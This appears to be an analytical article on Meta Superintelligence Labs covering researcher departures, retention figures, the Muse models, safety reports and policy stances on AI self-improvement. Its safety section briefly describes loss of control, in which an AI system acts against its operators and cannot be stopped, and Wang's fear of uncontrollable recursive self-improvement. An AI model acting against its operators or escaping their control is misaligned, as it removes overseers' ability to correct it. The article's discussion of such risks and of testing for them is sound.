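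By April 2026, five of the founding group of the start-up Thinking Machines had gone to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, The Next Web reported. Metz's arrival at Meta roughly offset Tulloch's resignation. Meta had other losses later in the year, including the team from the start-up Virtue AI, with which it parted ways in October (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*).

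### How Meta compares with other labs

Figures from two data companies allow a rough comparison between labs. SignalFire measured the share of each lab's hires from the previous two years who still worked there. The figures appeared in Fortune (2025) at the start of June 2025, before MSL existed, so they cover Meta before the expensive recruits came. Zeki Data, a British firm, counted how many people joined each lab for every one who left, and Fortune (2026) published the results in August 2026.

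| Lab | Two-year retention, mid-2025 (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure, August 2026 (Zeki Data) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 |

Meta had the lowest retention of the four labs in 2025. In Zeki's newer figures it is ahead of DeepMind and well behind the two independent labs. The newer figures are ratios of hires to departures, not retention rates, so the comparison doesn't show that Meta improved or that DeepMind got worse, though Fortune does describe DeepMind as losing the contest for talent. If two labs start with 1,000 people and each loses 100 in a year, both have lost a tenth of their staff. But if one hires 300 people and the other 2,200, their ratios are 3 and 22. Anthropic's 22 probably owes a lot to how fast it was growing.

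Meta's retention ranking depends just as much on which companies it is compared with. In another report, published in August 2025, SignalFire found that two engineers had joined Meta over the past year for each one who left. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) ranked Meta first on that basis, two months after SignalFire's earlier figures had put it last. Semafor compared Meta with large technology companies and excluded Anthropic and OpenAI, because their small staffs and short histories make retention hard to judge.

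SignalFire is a venture capital firm, so it has something to gain from the idea that talent is flowing to start-ups. Its praise of Meta is therefore perhaps more credible than its praise of Anthropic. Zeki's business is data of this kind, so it has a reason to want striking results but no obvious reason to favour one lab.

Meta's competitors look worse when judged by how many founders have left. Six of xAI's twelve founders had gone by February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). To match that share, Meta's eleven would have to have lost at least five people besides Yu. The comparison is a little unfair to xAI, which is older than MSL. But Thinking Machines is younger than xAI and has done worse. Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave it within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), and The Next Web, which defines the founding group more broadly,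 had already counted nine departures in April.

Google, which can match almost anyone's pay, also lost senior people in the summer of 2026. Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, went to Anthropic. In August Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three senior colleagues to start a company. Meta's turnover looks ordinary by comparison. Only an unusually high rate of loss would show that something was wrong with MSL in particular, and the known departures don't amount to one.

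### Why they left

Early payment explains these departures poorly, although critics of the offers would predict it as the cause. A recruit who receives a large sum in the first year, or stock that vests at once, has less reason to stay for a second. But Knight and Verma left within a month, when they could have received very little of any multi-year package, and companies often require people who leave that soon to repay a signing bonus. Tulloch left before completing a year and, unless his terms were unusual, would have received more by staying longer. These exits suggest that money on this scale didn't keep people who wanted to be elsewhere.

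Better offers explain more of the departures. Three of the four people in the August table went to OpenAI, where two of them had worked before, and OpenAI had promised in June to review its researchers' pay. Leading AI researchers also have far more choice than most people in technology, where SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) puts hiring at 75 per cent of its pre-pandemic level. In *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, Kahn and Goldman (2026) weigh the appeal of cash now against Thinking Machines shares that may never be worth anything. The appeal of cash helps Meta recruit from start-ups, and may be part of why Tulloch changed his mind about joining, but it gives Meta no advantage over Google.

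The evidence on management is mostly second-hand. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Zuckerberg and Wang disagreed over pace, with Zuckerberg pressing to move faster. Meta called this "manufactured tension without basis in fact". That same month Meta paused most hiring in MSL and split the division into four groups, which Stone described as "mundane" planning. Reorganisations drive people out, and The Decoder speculated that long-serving staff and much better-paid newcomers resented each other. A year later the Financial Times' *Inside Alexandr Wang’s bid to revive Meta’s AI edge* still found doubts about whether Wang could close the gap with competitors. But Knight, Verma and Nayak had given no public reasons for leaving when The Decoder wrote about them, so blaming Wang is guesswork.

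Agarwal partly explained why he left. He called it a "tough decision" and praised the team's "talent and compute density", the two things a researcher would most want from a serious lab. He had no need to flatter Meta, though farewell posts are usually polite. His wish for a different kind of risk sounds like the attraction of a start-up rather than a discovery that the research was a sham.

Doubts about the mission are clearer among people who never joined Meta. Some researchers told Field that they had turned down Meta, and TBD Lab in particular, because they wanted to work somewhere that matched their values, which ranged from AI safety to a wish for faster progress. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, the day before Tulloch's announcement, fearing that Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build something they might not be able to control. None of the Meta recruits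 whose reasons are public gave a comparable one. Yann LeCun had the clearest scientific disagreement at MSL, but he had already been at Meta for more than a decade when the recruits arrived.

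## What the lab has built and published since the hiring

People who call MSL a research lab can mean at least three things: that it builds models near the frontier, publishes science others can use, or works on problems specific to superintelligence, such as keeping control of systems that improve themselves. Most of MSL's visible output is models and the products built on them, while its scientific work and its work on control are harder to see.

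### The reorganisation and the October 2025 job cuts

In August 2025 Meta divided MSL into four groups. TBD Lab, under Wang, ran the large language models. A products group under Nat Friedman worked on putting them into apps and devices, and an infrastructure group ran the computing. FAIR, known for open-ended science, remained the research group, but Wang told staff that it would also supply ideas for TBD Lab's larger training runs.

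Two months later, Meta cut about 600 jobs in MSL, the New York Times reported on 22 October. The cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams, but not TBD Lab. About 3,000 people remained, so roughly one in six lost their jobs. Wang argued that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Zuckerberg had similarly told investors in July that superintelligence research needs a very small group.

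The cuts don't clearly fit a single purpose. Meta cut jobs in its product teams, which a company that cared only about products would probably have protected, and in FAIR, which a company that cared most about fundamental research would have protected. It spared the people who train its largest models, whom it needs for either purpose. FAIR's losses are still stronger evidence of the lab's purpose, because Meta funded FAIR to do research that no product needed yet. How strong that evidence is depends on how many of the 600 worked there, and there is no public count for each group.

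### LeCun's exit and FAIR's science

Yann LeCun, FAIR's founding director, left in November 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. His main stated reason was scientific. He wants to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves, remember what has happened and plan ahead, and he thinks LLMs will never be able to do this. He also disliked the new chain of command and said that nobody tells a researcher like him what to do.

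One would expect resignations over scientific method, like LeCun's, at a real research lab. But Meta's competitors had already turned the method he rejected, LLMs, into successful products. A company would choose LLMs whether it was in a hurry to catch up or believed they lead to superintelligence.

FAIR kept publishing after the cuts. In November 2025 it released speech-recognition models covering more than 1,600 languages, free for others to use. Meta has users in most of those languages, so even this work has an obvious application. In his August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg gives an example of invention at Meta, where researchers are generating new crystal structures suited to augmented-reality glasses. This is materials science, but for a device that Meta plans to sell. The essay's grandest scientific example, a set of open models of cells and proteins, comes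 not from MSL but from Biohub, which Zuckerberg started with his wife, Priscilla Chan.

### The Muse models

MSL released its first model on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months after Zuckerberg announced the division. Some accounts date the release to July, when version 1.1 came out.

| Date in 2026 | Release | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | A reasoning model that handles text, images, video and audio |
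| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | An update meant for low-cost agents |
| By early August | Muse Image and Muse Video | Models that generate pictures and video |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | A model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a personal computer |
| 8 September | Muse | An agent that sends emails and shops for its user |

Meta has released another update, Muse Spark 1.2. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called Muse Spark a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy, because the company kept the model's design and code private. Outsiders could download and study the Llama models, so in this respect MSL gives other scientists less than Meta's old AI teams did. Muse Glimmer is a partial exception, because Meta published its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it.

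Meta had no reasoning model a year before it released Muse Spark. At release, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark 52 points on its general index. FlowVideo AI's *Meta's Post-Llama Era Begins* (2026) reports that this put it fourth, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Independent rankings matter more than Meta's own after the trouble over Llama 4's scores.

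Muse Spark's strengths and weaknesses are better evidence of the lab's purpose than its rank. *Life After Llama* describes a model that led on some tests of health questions and of combining text with images, but fell short in coding and in agentic work, where a model carries out a task over many steps. Meta presented the results as proof that its redesigned architecture worked. Health advice and image recognition are useful in a consumer assistant and in glasses with a camera. Coding and long tasks matter much more for automating AI research, which is how people usually expect AI to start improving itself, so a lab racing towards self-improving systems would want to be strong in those areas first. But Meta may have been behind in coding without choosing to be.

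In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Muse Spark 1.1 still trailed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on an open-source coding benchmark, and that Meta did not say how the model compared with its competitors' newest models. Zuckerberg said at the time that the focus was on "strong agentic and multimodal models at very low cost". Low cost matters a great deal to Meta because it wants to give billions of people a free assistant. Meta and its competitors have released new models since July, so the comparison is a poor guide to where Meta stands in December.

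In his June 2025 memo, Zuckerberg aimed to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". If the frontier means the leading group, Meta roughly met that target with fourth place after nine months. If it means matching the best model at everything, Meta missed, because it was clearly behind in coding a year after the memo.

The famous recruits' contributions are hard to identify. The memo listed the models each of them had built for earlier employers, but Meta's reports on its own models give most of the credit to teams. The evaluation report for Muse Spark 1.1, for instance, lists two teams as its authors and one person to contact. Shengjia Zhao was chief scientist throughout. Jiahui Yu and Andrew Tulloch stayed until after models had launched, but what each did on those models isn't public.

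Even a lab with no interest in superintelligence would have wanted nearly everything in the table. Constellation Research's *Meta releases Muse Spark model, aims to get back into LLM race* (2026) called Muse Spark "purpose-built for Meta's products" and noted that Meta makes money from its AI through advertising and better services. In March 2026 Meta hired the founders and team of Dreamer, a start-up that helped people build agents. Meta launched its own agent about six months later.

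### What the safety reports disclose

MSL has published more about the dangers of its models than about how it builds them. On the day Muse Spark came out, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, a stricter version of the company's earlier rules for deciding whether a model is safe to release. The framework covers three catastrophic risks: help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators and they cannot stop it.

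Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the remaining risk acceptable for a model running inside the Meta AI assistant. In June, Meta published another report on Muse Spark Contemplating, a mode in which several copies of the model work on a hard problem together. Such a mode could in principle make a safe model dangerous, since a group of agents may be able to do what one cannot. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that the extra reasoning did not move the model across any risk threshold.

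Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) says that the model, the most capable Meta had evaluated by July 2026, reached the framework's "high risk" threshold for malicious use before Meta added safeguards. Meta says its safeguards brought the risk back to "moderate or lower", and it released the model on that basis. It rated the risk of loss of control "moderate or lower" even without safeguards.

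Meta wrote these assessments of its own models, though it used some outside methods. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*, MSL tested Muse Spark with PropensityBench, which looks at whether a model will choose to do something harmful in a high-stakes situation, not whether it can. Researchers at the university and Scale AI built the benchmark together. Because Meta has a stake in Scale, PropensityBench is less independent of Meta than the university's name might suggest.

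A company that sold only a popular assistant would have good reasons to test its models for weapons and hacking risks. It would have less need to test for loss of control, so MSL's loss-of-control tests are some evidence that it takes very advanced AI seriously. But the published reports mostly cover tests of whether a finished model is still controllable. To show that MSL has a research programme specific to superintelligence, they would need to contain much more work on how to control a model that is smarter than its makers.

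### The Virtue AI team

In June 2026 Meta hired three founders and other team members from Virtue AI, a start-up that tests and protects AI systems. According to an internal memo quoted in Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, Meta was shipping AI products "to billions of people" and building more capable agents, so it had to keep them safe and reliable. Two of the founders, Bo Li and Dawn Song, were to report to Friedman, the head of products. The third, Sanmi Koyejo, was to report to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR. The memo and the reporting lines suggest that Meta wanted the team mainly to secure the agent it was about to launch.

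By 2 October Meta was letting the team go. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Gold that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" and attributed this to clashing work styles. He added that MSL was still focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk. Virtue AI had worked for Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government's standards institute, so it seems unlikely that Meta let the team go for lack of competence.

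Nobody from Virtue AI has given a public account that would settle why Meta parted with the team within about a month of launching the Muse agent on 8 September. The timing looks bad, and it could mean that Meta wanted the specialists only until the product was out. But a plan to hire people for three months would be odd, and the team may have fit in badly, as teams that join a big company together often do.

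### Wang's warning and the policy Meta endorsed

On 22 November 2026 Wang wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving", just after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. Wang wrote that models would clearly become intelligent enough to automate all AI research, and that the obstacles now were practical: specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experiments. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI repeatedly builds better versions of itself. The post had more than 8 million views in half a day, according to figures Lichtenberg cites.

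Wang's warning would have been odd advertising for Meta, because he was praising a competitor's model for something Meta's had not done. Euronews' *Claude cracks famous maths problem, prompting safety warning from Meta* (2026) even named Claude first in its headline. Wang's tone also clashed with Zuckerberg's. In August, Zuckerberg had complained that AI developers' talk was "filled with doom" and written that he did not understand why anyone who expected AI to end most jobs would rush to build it. This disagreement makes the warning look sincere and less like a company line.

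Neither Wang nor Zuckerberg called for an immediate ban on recursive self-improvement in the statements quoted by Lichtenberg or by Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, though some later accounts credit Meta with supporting one. The call for a ban in Giella's article comes from Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, and applies to superintelligence itself. Wang opposed a "handover" of society to AI and said the industry should leave its default path. The specific policy he pointed to was Zuckerberg's proposal that all labs, including Meta's, use "the vast majority" of their computing power to serve people and customers instead of pursuing self-improvement.

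This proposal is far weaker than a ban. If "the vast majority" meant 90 per cent, a lab could still use a tenth of its computing for self-improvement. A tenth of Meta's capital budget for 2026 is about $14 billion, roughly what it paid for its stake in Scale AI. The proposal would restrict Meta little, because serving billions of users is already its business, and would restrict a competitor that was ahead in automating research more.

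Zuckerberg first made the proposal on 15 September, a few days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a coordinated slowdown. Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei, but Zuckerberg wrote that each lab should set its own safe pace (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He said that legal liability and users' dislike of disobedient agents already gave labs a reason to be careful, and that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to make it safe and secure. Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, read the post as a plug for Muse and an attempt by a company that was behind to avoid being slowed down. Barmann is openly hostile to Zuckerberg, but Meta does have a commercial motive. If Zuckerberg's account is right, Meta did delay Muse, but a company about to let an agent read people's email and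 spend their money would need to get security right anyway.

Meta has also endorsed a voluntary set of AI standards, which the heads of several AI companies agreed with President Trump on 29 September, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Companies that signed promised four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by their boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said Zuckerberg had begun thinking about the accord at a state dinner the week before, and *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that he drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord has some value because it commits Meta to oversight, but it does not commit the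 company to slow down or refrain from working on AI self-improvement.

### What Meta tells the public and investors

Zuckerberg's letter of July 2025, *Personal Superintelligence*, opened by claiming that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, which he called slow "but undeniable". On that day's results call he described self-improvement as the way to build something smarter than people. Fourteen months later he was asking labs to put most of their computing into work other than self-improvement. He may have become more worried about the risk, and may also have found that Meta's best prospects were in serving users, as the product reading would predict.

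Zuckerberg released the letter on results day, when he had to justify a large rise in spending. This is only weak evidence that the letter was marketing, because a chief executive with a sincere plan would also explain it on the day he asked shareholders to fund it. In his longer essay of August 2026, which was not tied to a results day, he explains "personal superintelligence" mostly through products: an agent that works around the clock, tools for making videos and apps, a tutor with "a PhD in every subject", and glasses for using them. Free versions would be open to billions of people, and those who wanted more computing power would bid for it in an auction.

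Ellen Goodman (2026) objected in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* that giving everyone access to a product does not give them power over it. She argued that superintelligence for all is impossible while Meta and a few other companies monopolise the computers it runs on. She cited an estimate that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing. Meta is spending heavily to catch up.

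Zuckerberg gave investors a similar message in January 2026, telling them to expect "a big year for delivering personal superintelligence". Meta then raised the bottom of its forecast for the year's capital spending in every quarterly report, from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October. The top of the range is now $145 billion, and the midpoint is about twice what Meta planned to spend in 2025. Most of the increase pays for AI infrastructure, which can train new models or run existing ones for users. Meta has not said how it divides that computing between the two uses, so the total shows how much it is willing to spend on AI but not which kind of AI the money is for.

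Shareholders seem to have cared more about results than about talk of superintelligence. Meta's stock rose 6 per cent on the day it released Muse Spark, ten months after it had started using the word. Shareholders may be less pleased with Meta's shopping agent. Wallace (2026), in *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple’s terms*, points out that such an agent could disrupt the advertising business that pays for the lab, since an agent has no reason to look at advertisements. Meta launched one anyway, risking its income for the sake of another product.
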